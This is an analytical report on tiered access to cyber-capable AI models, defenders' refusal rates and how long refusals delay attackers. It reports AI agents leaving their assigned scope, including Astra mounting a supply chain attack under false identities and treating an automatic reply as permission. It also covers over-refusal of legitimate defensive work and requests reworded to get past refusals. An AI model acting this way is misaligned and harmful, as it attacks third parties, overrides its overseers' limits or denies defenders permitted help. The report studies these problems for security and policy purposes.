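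OpenAI's list of forbidden work depends on permission, so attacking a server may be acceptable if its owner has agreed. Anthropic also forbids some effects regardless of who has agreed to them. But Anthropic's higher access tiers seem to allow some work that Fable 5's classifiers should always block for the public. For example, Red Team Access covers imitating real attackers and building offensive tools, which would often involve hiding from antivirus software.

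For many of its security requirements, Anthropic relies on what organisations report about themselves. Applicants must "attest" that they change their API keys, control their devices and check their employees' backgrounds. Anthropic can enforce some settings itself; on its own API platform, for example, a workspace with Red Team Access stays inactive until the customer turns off API keys. But Anthropic cannot easily tell whether a background check was adequate.

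### What a relaxed setting changes

In August, OpenAI published the results of tests measuring how often its models respond to advanced security requests, such as developing an exploit chain, getting past a login or gaining higher rights on a machine.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary account | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
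| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the classifiers around Sol but leaves the refusals Sol learned in training. The rise from 1.5 to 2 per cent therefore means that the classifiers were the only obstacle for about one request in 200. Sol refused almost all the others, and OpenAI had to train a different model to get answers to them.

One request was for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies, which can contain login tokens. Sol refused with and without its classifiers, and so did GPT-5.5-Cyber, but GPT-5.6-Cyber answered. A professional tester might use such a tool to show what an intruder could take, but a thief would want the same tool.

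These figures do not measure how useful Blue is for ordinary defence, because the test consists of requests that OpenAI mostly reserves for Red. Vetted accounts have been able to get exploits for published flaws since at least May. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* suggests that approved organisations check their access by requesting an exploit for a known 2025 flaw and running it only on their own machine. A better test of Blue would measure how often it completes requests like this and routine work such as malware analysis, with and without the classifiers.

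The test is also a poor measure of skill, because a completed request may contain a wrong answer. GPT-5.6-Cyber's advantage over Sol is much smaller on tests of ability. According to OpenAI, it did worse than Sol at finding and reporting flaws, probably because it sometimes wrote shorter reports, and it also scored lower on the standard version of ExploitBench. An organisation that moves from Blue to Red therefore gets a model that refuses less often but is not better at every task.

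Sol refused about 98 per cent of forbidden requests in earlier tests, but only 59 per cent when OpenAI later tried to get around the safeguards. Although the two sets of requests differed, a gap this large suggests that trained refusals work much better against plain requests than against someone determined to avoid them.

### What replaces refusal

When a model completes 95 per cent of sensitive requests, its refusals no longer protect outsiders, so protection has to come from limits on who can send requests and what the agent can do with them.

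OpenAI advises customers to state which systems and actions they have authorised, then use permission settings to enforce those limits. In its programming tool Codex, an automatic reviewer can check any action that needs extra permissions before the agent carries it out, and block it if it looks destructive. OpenAI "strongly" encourages customers to use this reviewer but does not require it. It also recommends running agents in an environment isolated from the open internet and important systems.

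OpenAI added further checks for GPT-6 Cyber. The model contacts OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, and OpenAI watches for signs that the model is breaking rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Business Today adds that work on critical infrastructure gets special oversight.

The list of approved network addresses limits where requests to the model come from, which makes a stolen API key much less useful. It doesn't control which systems the agent attacks, so the customer has to limit those by restricting the agent's own connections, as Anthropic requires at its two higher tiers.

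Much of the enforcement therefore depends on the customer. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio approves of OpenAI's advice on closed environments but points out that enforcement "lives in your infrastructure, not in the model". A careful bank may have staff who can build and test such an environment, but a small firm may not, and its agent could do just as much damage to others.

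To monitor how a model is used, the developer must keep records or at least have access to them. Anthropic's programme normally requires that people can review automatic safety warnings. Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to models, does not yet support such review, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations with an exemption from data retention. Anthropic is preparing an arrangement that would let eligible customers keep the records in storage they control. Until then, some customers with sensitive data can have fewer refusals without Anthropic keeping any record for later review.

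### Does the agent stay on its assigned target?

An honest customer's agent can still cause harm by attacking something outside its task, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, and tests this with ExploitGym Honeypot, a simulation based on that incident. GPT-5.6-Cyber stayed within its scope in 94.49 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 99.93 per cent, according to Business Today. Both models ran without the safety prompts that OpenAI adds in actual use.

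The failure rate fell from about one run in 18 to one in 1,400. Even the lower rate could matter to a customer who runs many agents. If 1,200 agents, about as many as communicated in the Hugging Face incident, each had an independent 0.07 per cent chance of leaving their scope, the chance that at least one would leave is about 57 per cent (1 − 0.9993¹²⁰⁰). At GPT-5.6-Cyber's rate of one in 18, about 66 would. These numbers illustrate the effect of scale and are not a forecast, because ordinary work may prompt fewer failures than a test designed to provoke them.

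The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI also included a simulation of the Hugging Face attack in GPT-6 Cyber's training. The model's high score may therefore be partly due to training on this particular situation. After a similar test of Astra, OpenAI added a note to that model's system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

A model's behaviour can depend heavily on the test setting. In OpenAI's test, Astra never attacked the surrounding systems, but in AISI's simulation it attacked targets outside its scope in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

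AISI ran the models in an isolated environment with the classifiers off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra received a summary of earlier failed attempts and then proposed a supply chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. The attack was not part of its task. Astra wrote malicious code for another organisation's software and used false identities to persuade a reviewer to accept it. Mythos 5 had tried something similar against a real project during AISI's tests in July.

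According to Help Net Security, AISI then changed the instructions to name the local systems the agent could attack and rule out everything else. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet. It often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did, but an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking for permission is therefore a useful safeguard only if a person answers, or if the system stops the agent until someone does.

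The main limitation of AISI's test is that the models may have noticed the simulation. A model that suspects its behaviour is being tested may be more careful than usual, which would make the honeypot results look too good. A model that thinks nobody can be hurt may be less careful, which would make AISI's results look too bad. But a model that wrongly thinks so can still do real harm. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 decided it was in a simulation while it was breaking into a real company.

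At launch, OpenAI presented Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the launch announcement for omitting contrary findings from independent testers, although OpenAI included them in the system card. AISI's results show that a customer should not rely on the model alone to respect a written scope. Because AISI's test did not cover GPT-6 Cyber, the results can't show whether the newer training would have prevented these attacks.

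### Stolen accounts

An account with fewer refusals is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. In an email to users, which one of them posted on bubbles.town, OpenAI acknowledged this and announced that individuals would need a physical security key. It first set a deadline of 1 September and later gave existing users until 1 October.

A fake login page can trick someone into typing a password but cannot copy the secret stored on the key. An article on the FIDO Alliance's site argues that this makes stolen accounts harder and more expensive to resell. The alliance is the industry group behind the keys' standard. If a user removes the key from their account, OpenAI can withdraw access and require a new identity check.

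Security keys protect the login, but a thief may steal the token that a website issues afterwards, as the criminals in Anthropic's September report did. They also used one victim's AI access key for about three weeks. Replacing access keys every seven days would have ended this sooner, unless the thieves could also steal each new key. OpenAI's restriction to approved network addresses would force a thief to work through the customer's own network, where the customer might notice.

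Identity checks can fail too. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts after it found a technical problem in its verification process, and asked their owners to apply again. It called the problem its own error but did not say how many accounts lost access or whether anyone had used one for an attack.

### Dishonest insiders

Vetting is least effective against someone who passes it honestly and then attacks a company that never hired them to test its security. The security key would not prevent this, because it only confirms that the right person has logged in.

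Anthropic tries to limit how many people are in this position. An organisation with Red Team Access may add only members of the team named in its application, up to a limit of 75 people including administrators. If it goes over the limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it complies. Both companies also let administrators give different employees different levels of access, so an analyst who reads security logs need not have permission to write exploits.

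Background checks and records may deter an insider, and records can help an investigator afterwards. But during an attack, the model may receive the same commands from a dishonest tester as from an honest one. Anthropic requires an in-house red team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This requirement makes the customer check the authorisation, but it does not give Anthropic a list of approved targets to compare with the agent's actions.

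A register of targets would make that comparison possible, but testers would have to give the developer a detailed map of what their clients plan to test. The register would be valuable to thieves, and it would be hard to keep current when a test leads unexpectedly from one system to another.

### Resale through products

A vetted company could pass its access on to unvetted customers. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users to resell access, relay other people's requests or build the model into a product for outsiders. It makes an exception for companies in a separate partner programme, including IBM, Accenture and CrowdStrike. Shivam reports in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* that the models stay with the partners, who can verify their customers' identities, define what a test covers and keep logs, depending on the job.

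Anthropic's rules are more specific. A security firm may use Claude for a client if the firm's own staff operate the model and the client sees only finished work that those staff have reviewed. A product may use Claude for defensive tasks if customers cannot direct the model, customers cannot see its unedited output, and data retention is on. Each service or product needs its own approval. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. These carry the greatest risk because they would effectively resell the model itself.

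Even if a security firm's customers can't use the model themselves, they could ask the firm to test systems they don't own. For example, a criminal could pose as a company's manager and order a penetration test of its network. Security firms faced this problem before AI, but a faster agent leaves them less time to discover the deception.

### Small firms and independent researchers

Large organisations are often the easiest applicants to verify. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access must document its company's security programme, for example with the relevant part of an annual report, a recognised certificate or a bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year. OpenAI also considers, among other things, an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which a company with thousands of customers can show more easily than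 one researcher.

Anthropic offers smaller testing firms other ways to qualify. A firm can show a recent credit in its own name for finding a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. Without that or similar proof, it must have been registered for at least a year, have two testers with recognised certificates, publish information about its services and show evidence of recent work. These requirements make it harder for a criminal to qualify with a newly invented firm, but they also exclude skilled newcomers.

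OpenAI subsidises access for critical infrastructure organisations, non-profits and open-source maintainers through *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. It has also announced a $1 billion initiative to support defenders of systems such as power grids and water supplies, according to The Vanguard USA. The credits reduce the cost of using a model, but applying for them does not guarantee access to one.

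Independent researchers remain at a disadvantage in both programmes because they can apply for Blue or Defense Access but not for the tiers meant for exploit development. A researcher who has set up a company might meet Anthropic's requirements with a single CVE credit in the company's name, while an equally skilled researcher applying as an individual could not get Red Team Access.

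## What do refusals cost defenders?

When a model refuses a defender's request, the defender has to spend time and effort getting the work done another way. The accounting firm's administrator could rephrase her request, switch to another model or study the flaw by hand. If she has no time for any of these, the flaw stays unfixed. Researchers have measured how often models refuse defensive work, but have published very little about what happens afterwards.

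### Refusals in a student competition

In the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend running systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges between these students and language models. Every request came from an authorised defender, yet the models refused 12.2 per cent of them, counting vague answers that avoided useful detail as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o refused 10.2 per cent, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, refused 6.6 per cent.

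| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system (tightening its settings) | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of the others. The two groups contain different requests, although Campbell and colleagues describe them as equivalent in meaning, and the requests with attack words may also ask for riskier things. One student, for example, wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The student meant to use it to train competitors, but an attacker could use the same tool.

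The models were more likely to refuse students who said they were authorised. The refusal rate was 21.8 per cent for requests that mentioned a defending team, the competition or permission, and 11.6 per cent for those that did not. Scale Labs, part of the company where the researchers work, suggests that models treat such a claim as confirmation that the task is dangerous. When the researchers rewrote refused requests without the claim, the rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. Some of this drop may be chance, because a model may refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time.

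The study detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help". In a check of 200 responses, this method counted 100 refusals and human judges counted 70, so Campbell and colleagues call their rates upper bounds. The overall rate may still be about right. The method flagged half of the checked responses but only 12.2 per cent of the full set, so flagged responses were apparently overrepresented in the check. The reported agreement with the judges implies that the method wrongly flagged 35 responses and missed 5 refusals. Unflagged responses outnumber flagged ones by seven to one in the full set, so missed refusals there could roughly cancel out the wrong flags. The rates for individual tasks are less certain.

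A bigger problem is that all three models date from 2024, before developers added the cyber classifiers that now block many requests.

### Newer models

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested more recent models on both defence and attack. For defence, an agent searched the security logs of a fictional company to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. For attack, it tried 39 capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench. Each model attempted every question and challenge three times.

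| Model | Refused, log investigation (of 93) | Score, log investigation | Refused, attack challenges (of 117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 81.0% | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 83.7% | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 92.1% | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 91.4% | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 93.9% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 88.4% | 117 |

The models rarely refused to investigate logs, which fits the result from the student competition. Fable 5 refused at some point in five runs but got 89 of its 93 answers right, so at least one of those five runs still ended in a correct answer.

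The attack challenges show how much stricter developers have become. Sol refused 106 attempts, while the older GPT-5.5 refused 7. Fable 5 refused all 117 before using any tools. Developers want to block exploit writing by ordinary users, so these refusals are not clearly mistakes, but they also affect people who use such puzzles to learn or practise.

How much a refusal hinders a defender also depends on the next-best model. Anthropic can redirect requests blocked on Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, which solved 76.2 per cent of the attack challenges and scored higher than Fable 5 on the logs. A defender who could switch to Opus 4.8 would have lost little on these tasks except the time spent switching.

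The models may have remembered some answers, because the log questions have been public for years. Kassianik and colleagues ran the GPT-5.6 models both before and after OpenAI verified their account, so an unverified user might get more refusals. Their test does not separately measure hardening or malware analysis, the tasks the 2024 models refused most often.

### What two public indexes count

On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published a Safety Index that penalises both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests it answers, and gives more weight to the first share.

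This weighting can favour a model that blocks many legitimate requests. Suppose, for illustration, that refusing harmful requests counted twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refused 99 per cent of harmful requests and answered 70 per cent of harmless ones would score 89. A model that refused 85 per cent and answered 95 per cent would score 88, although it would refuse only a sixth as many legitimate requests.

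Only part of the index concerns security. One of its five evaluations, CyberSecEval-AA, has security in its name. Another is based on FORTRESS, which covers chemical, nuclear and other weapons, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity, according to Scale Labs' *Fortress*. A third, OR-Bench, tests for excessive refusals in general. The index also lists offensive cyber among the harms it covers, so its adversarial test may include some security requests.

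The index also leaves out the requests that cause most of the disagreement. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, while the administrator's request for proof that a flaw is exploitable has an obvious legitimate use. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model will help defenders with dual-use work.

The Cyber Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in September, comes closer to measuring what defenders need to know. Its agents work from source code to find flaws, reproduce some of them and repair them, and never have to write a working exploit. The results list safety blocks as well as successes, so a security team can see whether a model failed for lack of skill or because a safeguard stopped it. Since all the tasks are defensive, every block is a false positive. The first version does not cover incident response, where the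 best-known case occurred.

### People whose work was blocked

After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's staff asked their usual cloud-based model to help with the forensic investigation. Bianco (2026) reports in *The safety penalty* that the model refused. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, but switching models delayed the response. Bianco, who works at Cisco's security research group Talos, was not part of the team and does not say how long the delay lasted.

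Still, this is the most serious case, because the staff were investigating a real intrusion into their own systems, and attackers might have had further access while the staff looked for another model. The responders also had to work with a model whose safeguards were on, although the attacking agents had run without classifiers.

Other cases come from security researchers who used Anthropic's Claude Code in April 2026. Tim Becker tried to resume several exploit-development sessions, and each returned the same error, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb. Other users found that earlier material in a conversation could cause Claude Code to block even a simple follow-up message. They had to start a new session and lost the context they had built up. Anthropic offered a form for requesting an exemption, but it was unclear how long approval took. PiunikaWeb does not report whether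 Becker got one.

The block on Becker was probably intentional, because Anthropic wants to restrict exploit development. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes a block that looks more like a mistake. He asked Claude Code about new settings for git hooks, small programs that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code, and it blocked the question as a policy violation. The error message suggested using an older model and linked to the Cyber Verification Program, which approved Helton a few days after he applied.

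The approval excluded ransomware, one of the clearest examples of forbidden work, but Helton reports that Claude Code still wrote some for him. The safeguards had earlier blocked a fairly ordinary question. Helton doubts that the vetting was thorough.

These cases are real, but they cannot show how common the problem is. People who lose hours to a block are more likely to write about it than people whose requests go through, and some who are blocked give up without telling anyone.

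### The "safety penalty"

Bianco uses the term "safety penalty" for the time and effort that defenders lose when safeguards meant for the general public block legitimate security work. If a model refuses to explain a piece of malware, an analyst has to work out what it does by hand, perhaps during an attack. Attackers avoid the penalty by using models that don't refuse them.

The argument also depends on how much better the restricted models are than the alternatives. Bianco thinks the penalty was once worth accepting because the leading closed models were far ahead. He now sees safeguards getting stricter while open-weight models have closed most of the gap, so defenders accept a larger penalty for a smaller advantage.

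In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, the newest models refused far more of the attack challenges than their predecessors. Whether open-weight models did better than closed ones depended on the task. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 86.4 per cent of the attack challenges without a refusal, more than any closed model in the table except GPT-5.5. But DeepSeek v4 Pro scored about 78 per cent on the log task, well behind Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A team that switched from those closed models to v4 Pro to avoid a few refusals would have got worse answers on that task.

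Bianco's remedy is "operational sovereignty", in which the organisation, not its supplier, has the final say over what its AI may do. He recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse, use the results to plan, and either keep a fallback model ready or use one that does not refuse at all.

Tracking refusals takes little effort and would give teams evidence they now lack. Preparing a fallback is harder. Hugging Face could switch quickly because running open-weight models is its business, and Bianco accepts that most organisations lack that expertise. The accounting firm would probably have to pay an outside company to prepare one. A defender that uses only a model that never refuses also loses safeguards that can help keep its own agents in check, as Bianco partly concedes.

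### Tiers, faster approval and narrower rules

OpenAI addresses this problem with Daybreak Blue, its access tier for defensive work. In Infosecurity Magazine, Alex Goller of Illumio says it closes the gap that left Hugging Face's responders without frontier models. His claim is plausible for log analysis, since GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of the log questions. But Sol's trained refusals remain under Blue, so an approved responder who needs to reproduce the intruder's exploit may still get no help.

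Defenders also need to get approval before an attack begins. Helton waited a few days, and even Anthropic's current two-day target would be too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which spread in less than 13 hours. A company with a security team can apply in advance, but a small firm may not realise it needs access until someone has broken in.

Faster decisions would not help people who cannot qualify, such as a researcher who develops exploits but has no organisation to apply through. Speed may also weaken the checks. Helton's experience suggests that an applicant can be approved quickly and then receive help that the programme forbids.

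Narrower rules would help people without approval too. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused one request to search cloud storage for files likely to contain passwords, download them and delete the logs, but carried out another that differed only in its introduction. Changing the introduction was enough to get a harmful request through, and in the student competition, honest claims of authorisation seemed to make refusals more likely. Rules based on what the request would accomplish could reduce both mistakes.

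*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes one way to score a model's answers. The paper is from Scale AI, which sells tests of this kind. It scores what the user asked for separately from how far the answer would bring the user towards causing harm, so an explanation of ransomware can pass while working ransomware fails. It also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure by the model.

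This should help most with malware analysis and hardening, where the defender usually needs an explanation or a safer setting rather than attack code. It does much less for the administrator, who needs the exploit itself. Developers also do not always move towards narrower rules. Anthropic, for example, adopted a stricter classifier after the Amazon report.

### What nobody has counted

No one has published a figure for how many security fixes or investigations refusals have delayed. AI developers can count blocked requests, but a block may delay a user by ten seconds or stop an investigation for a day. They also don't know for certain which blocked users were defenders. Oathout and colleagues write that the people asking for security help are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders, but give no data.

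The student competition could have provided a first estimate, because it gave each team a score. Campbell and colleagues say they calculated how the scores related to the teams' refusal rates, but they don't report the result. Even a clear link would be hard to interpret, because a team in trouble may send more requests about malware and so get more refusals.

A randomised trial would be more informative. Researchers could give security teams the same simulated break-in, turn the safeguards on for half the teams, and measure how long each team takes to find the intruder and close the flaw. Teams with safeguards should be free to rephrase requests or switch models, as Hugging Face's staff did, because otherwise the trial would exaggerate how much refusals slow defenders.

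## How much do refusals delay attackers?

A refusal keeps an attacker from using one developer's model, but the protection lasts only until an equally capable model without safeguards appears. The value of refusals therefore depends on how long that takes and how many flaws defenders fix in the meantime.

Attackers who want a model without safeguards will probably use an open-weight one. Its developer cannot monitor or ban the people who download it, and users can often undo its trained refusals easily. Open-weight models take months to catch up with the best closed ones, and AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. Refusals can delay attackers by at most the length of the gap, and by less if attackers get around them or steal a vetted account.

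### How far behind open-weight models are

In July 2026 AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. It matched each open-weight model with the closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which gives the upper figure of almost seven months. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

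AISI has more confidence in the results from short tasks because it has many more short tasks than ranges. But a real intrusion is more like a range, so the longer gap may be more relevant to attacks on whole networks.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Safeguards hardly hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI just tried again.

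The comparison is weaker evidence about the most advanced skills, which developers most want to withhold, because only 8 of the 70 tasks were at the level of an expert with more than ten years' experience. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If the usual gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between early August and early November 2026.

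A newer test came too early to check this. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a Chinese model released on 16 July, 14 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two institutes found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the most recent frontier models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it did better than GLM-5.2 but could not reach the hardest levels of ExploitBench. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development.

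*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimates that the open-weight GLM-5, an earlier model from the same family as GLM-5.2, is 5.7 months behind the closed frontier, which is within AISI's range. It also estimates that the length of task the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If both estimates are right, GLM-5 can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

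### Can smaller models find the same flaws?

Refusals delay attackers even less if weaker models can already find the flaws that Anthropic publicised. The security company Aisle reported replicating many of Anthropic's findings with small models. Such a result is weaker evidence if the researchers told the model where to look.

In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the developer who added the faulty network code to OpenBSD in 1998 describes a replication. The developer knew exactly where the flaw was and aimed an automated workflow at that old code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model than Mythos Preview, for the first analysis.

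Choosing the code in advance removes most of the search. Anthropic also gave each agent a single file to start from, but it needed about a thousand runs because it didn't know which file mattered. The replication is comparable only to the run that succeeded. An attacker with a weaker model could still pay for the whole search and discard the false reports automatically, but nobody has published how many more runs the weaker model would need.

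Carlini and colleagues report a fairer comparison, in which no model got a hint. They ran several Claude models once on each of about 7,000 entry points (places where a program takes in data) in roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash from each run from 1 to 5, where 5 means full control of the program.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each produced about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, and Mythos Preview produced 595. In the most severe grade, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully updated programs, and the two older models took control of none. The older models were therefore much further behind at turning crashes into something an attacker could use than at finding them. Refusing to write exploits probably delays attackers more than refusing to look for flaws does.

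### How quickly maintainers fix the flaws

Extra time helps defenders only if they use it to fix software. The share of the flaws Anthropic found that had a known fix rose from less than 1 per cent in April 2026 to about 12 per cent (629 of 5,087) by 2 November. Some of this increase is because the April figure, unlike the November one, also included flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported to anyone.

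Even if all 629 fixes came after the April announcement, maintainers completed only about 21 a week. At that rate, the other 4,458 would take about four years, or less if Anthropic does not know about every fix.

Part of the delay comes before a maintainer hears of the flaw. Anthropic pays security professionals to check its reports before sending them, to avoid flooding maintainers with doubtful ones. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says that many maintainers already have more reports to sort through but no more time or money. In the programme it describes, engineers working with OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits review the findings and help write the fixes.

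The dashboard may also omit some of the most important repairs. Glasswing partners such as Apple and Microsoft use Mythos Preview on their own products, and a count of flaws that Anthropic reported would not include the flaws these partners find themselves. Anthropic expected partners to share what they learn only "to the extent they're able".

Defenders have fixed many flaws in Firefox but have also missed many. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic had publicised 271 Firefox flaws by May. In November OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81, all of which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated as high severity. A Mozilla engineer quoted by Help Net Security said that several generations of frontier models had already helped to harden the browser. Mozilla has released fixes for many of the 81, but the next model may find more flaws.

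### What OpenAI's Linux numbers count

OpenAI ran its Linux project in mid-October 2026 on the latest kernel, with the standard protections of a common desktop system switched on. The widely reported totals come from different stages of the project, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) explains most of them.

| Number | What it counts |
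|---|---|
| 2,308 | Possible flaws that agents found in 12 hours, after narrowing the search to about 7 per cent of the code |
| 1,724 | Possible flaws that other agents then managed to trigger on isolated machines |
| 1,169 | Working exploits that turn an ordinary user into an administrator |
| 948 | Different flaws behind those exploits |
| 588 | Flaws among the 948 that were previously unknown |
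| 304 | Critical findings that OpenAI had sent to maintainers with proposed fixes |

IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* gives both of the last two figures. The agents tried to exploit only the most promising flaws, so 948 of the 1,724 flaws, or 55 per cent, is not a success rate.

Other people knew about many of these flaws too. When OpenAI finished its analysis after ten days, Linux developers had already fixed 61 of the 948, and people were publicly reporting and discussing another 299. Subtracting both groups leaves exactly 588, so "previously unknown" probably means that nobody had fixed or publicly discussed the flaw by then. If so, more than a third were already public or became public within days. Keeping a flaw secret until maintainers are ready gives less protection when several groups are searching the same code with similar tools.

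The 304 reports also cannot cover all the unknown flaws, because when OpenAI announced the results, it had working exploits for at least 284 nonpublic flaws that it had not yet reported. It was reporting the most serious flaws first, as the Linux developers had suggested. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, states that the owners had received every report and fixed every flaw, but this conflicts with Help Net Security's more detailed account.

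Unreviewed totals deserve caution. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but OpenAI's human reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different zero-day from the assigned one. OpenAI then added an independent check for this error.

The project cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 for each exploited flaw. OpenAI also tried an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google contest with a hardened kernel that exposes less code to attack. It spent about $33,000 there and got 21 exploits, or about $1,570 each. The hardening raised the cost per exploit by less than a quarter, although a larger search might have run out of easy flaws.

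The Linux developers show some sign of keeping up. On 8 November Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, and added that this "sounds lovely if true". But ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* also reports, citing Google, that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month across all software had more than doubled since January, and that the number attackers exploited had risen similarly.

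### How a patch helps an attacker

A patch (an update that fixes a flaw) also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how fast Claude models can do this.

The researchers used flaws that became public after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned about them in training. One set was 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages, and the other was 21 Windows kernel flaws that Microsoft fixed in January and February 2026.

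Windows was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. According to Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours*, the model had to work from the updated program files, public information about the flaws and the output of a decompiler, a tool that turns a finished program back into approximate source code.

Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* reports that Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws and produced 8 exploits that gave an ordinary user higher privileges. The slowest took 5.7 hours. The 8 exploits cost about $15,700 in total, or almost $2,000 each.

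The model produced its first proof of concept within 31 minutes. This was probably a crash, since the study seems to use "proof of concept" for an input that triggers the flaw. The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* counts all 18 crashes as exploits, but 10 of those flaws apparently led only to a crash.

The Stack also notes that Microsoft had rated exploitation of 14 of the 21 flaws as "less likely" or "unlikely". If each of the eight exploits used a different flaw, at least one used one of those 14, since there were only seven others. Companies that use these ratings to decide which updates to delay may therefore install some too late.

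Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 8 of the 18 patched Firefox flaws in about twelve hours. It had the first one within an hour of the patch appearing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*. The version of Firefox with the fix came out 18 days later. Firefox's developers work in public, so an attacker could have read the fix during those 18 days, before ordinary users could install it.

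Weaker models wrote far fewer Firefox exploits. With their safeguards off, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performs about as well as Opus 4.6 on short tasks, so an attacker using it might also have written one or two. Refusals by Mythos-class models therefore still hinder attackers after a flaw becomes public, but don't stop them completely.

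### Comparing the delays

Anthropic allows 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing its details (90 days plus 45 more). Open-weight models are estimated to lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, or about 122 to 213 days. If a maintainer learns of a flaw on the day a new closed model appears and needs the full 135 days to fix it, the fix would come about 13 days after an equally capable open-weight model under the lower estimate, or about 78 days before it under the upper one.

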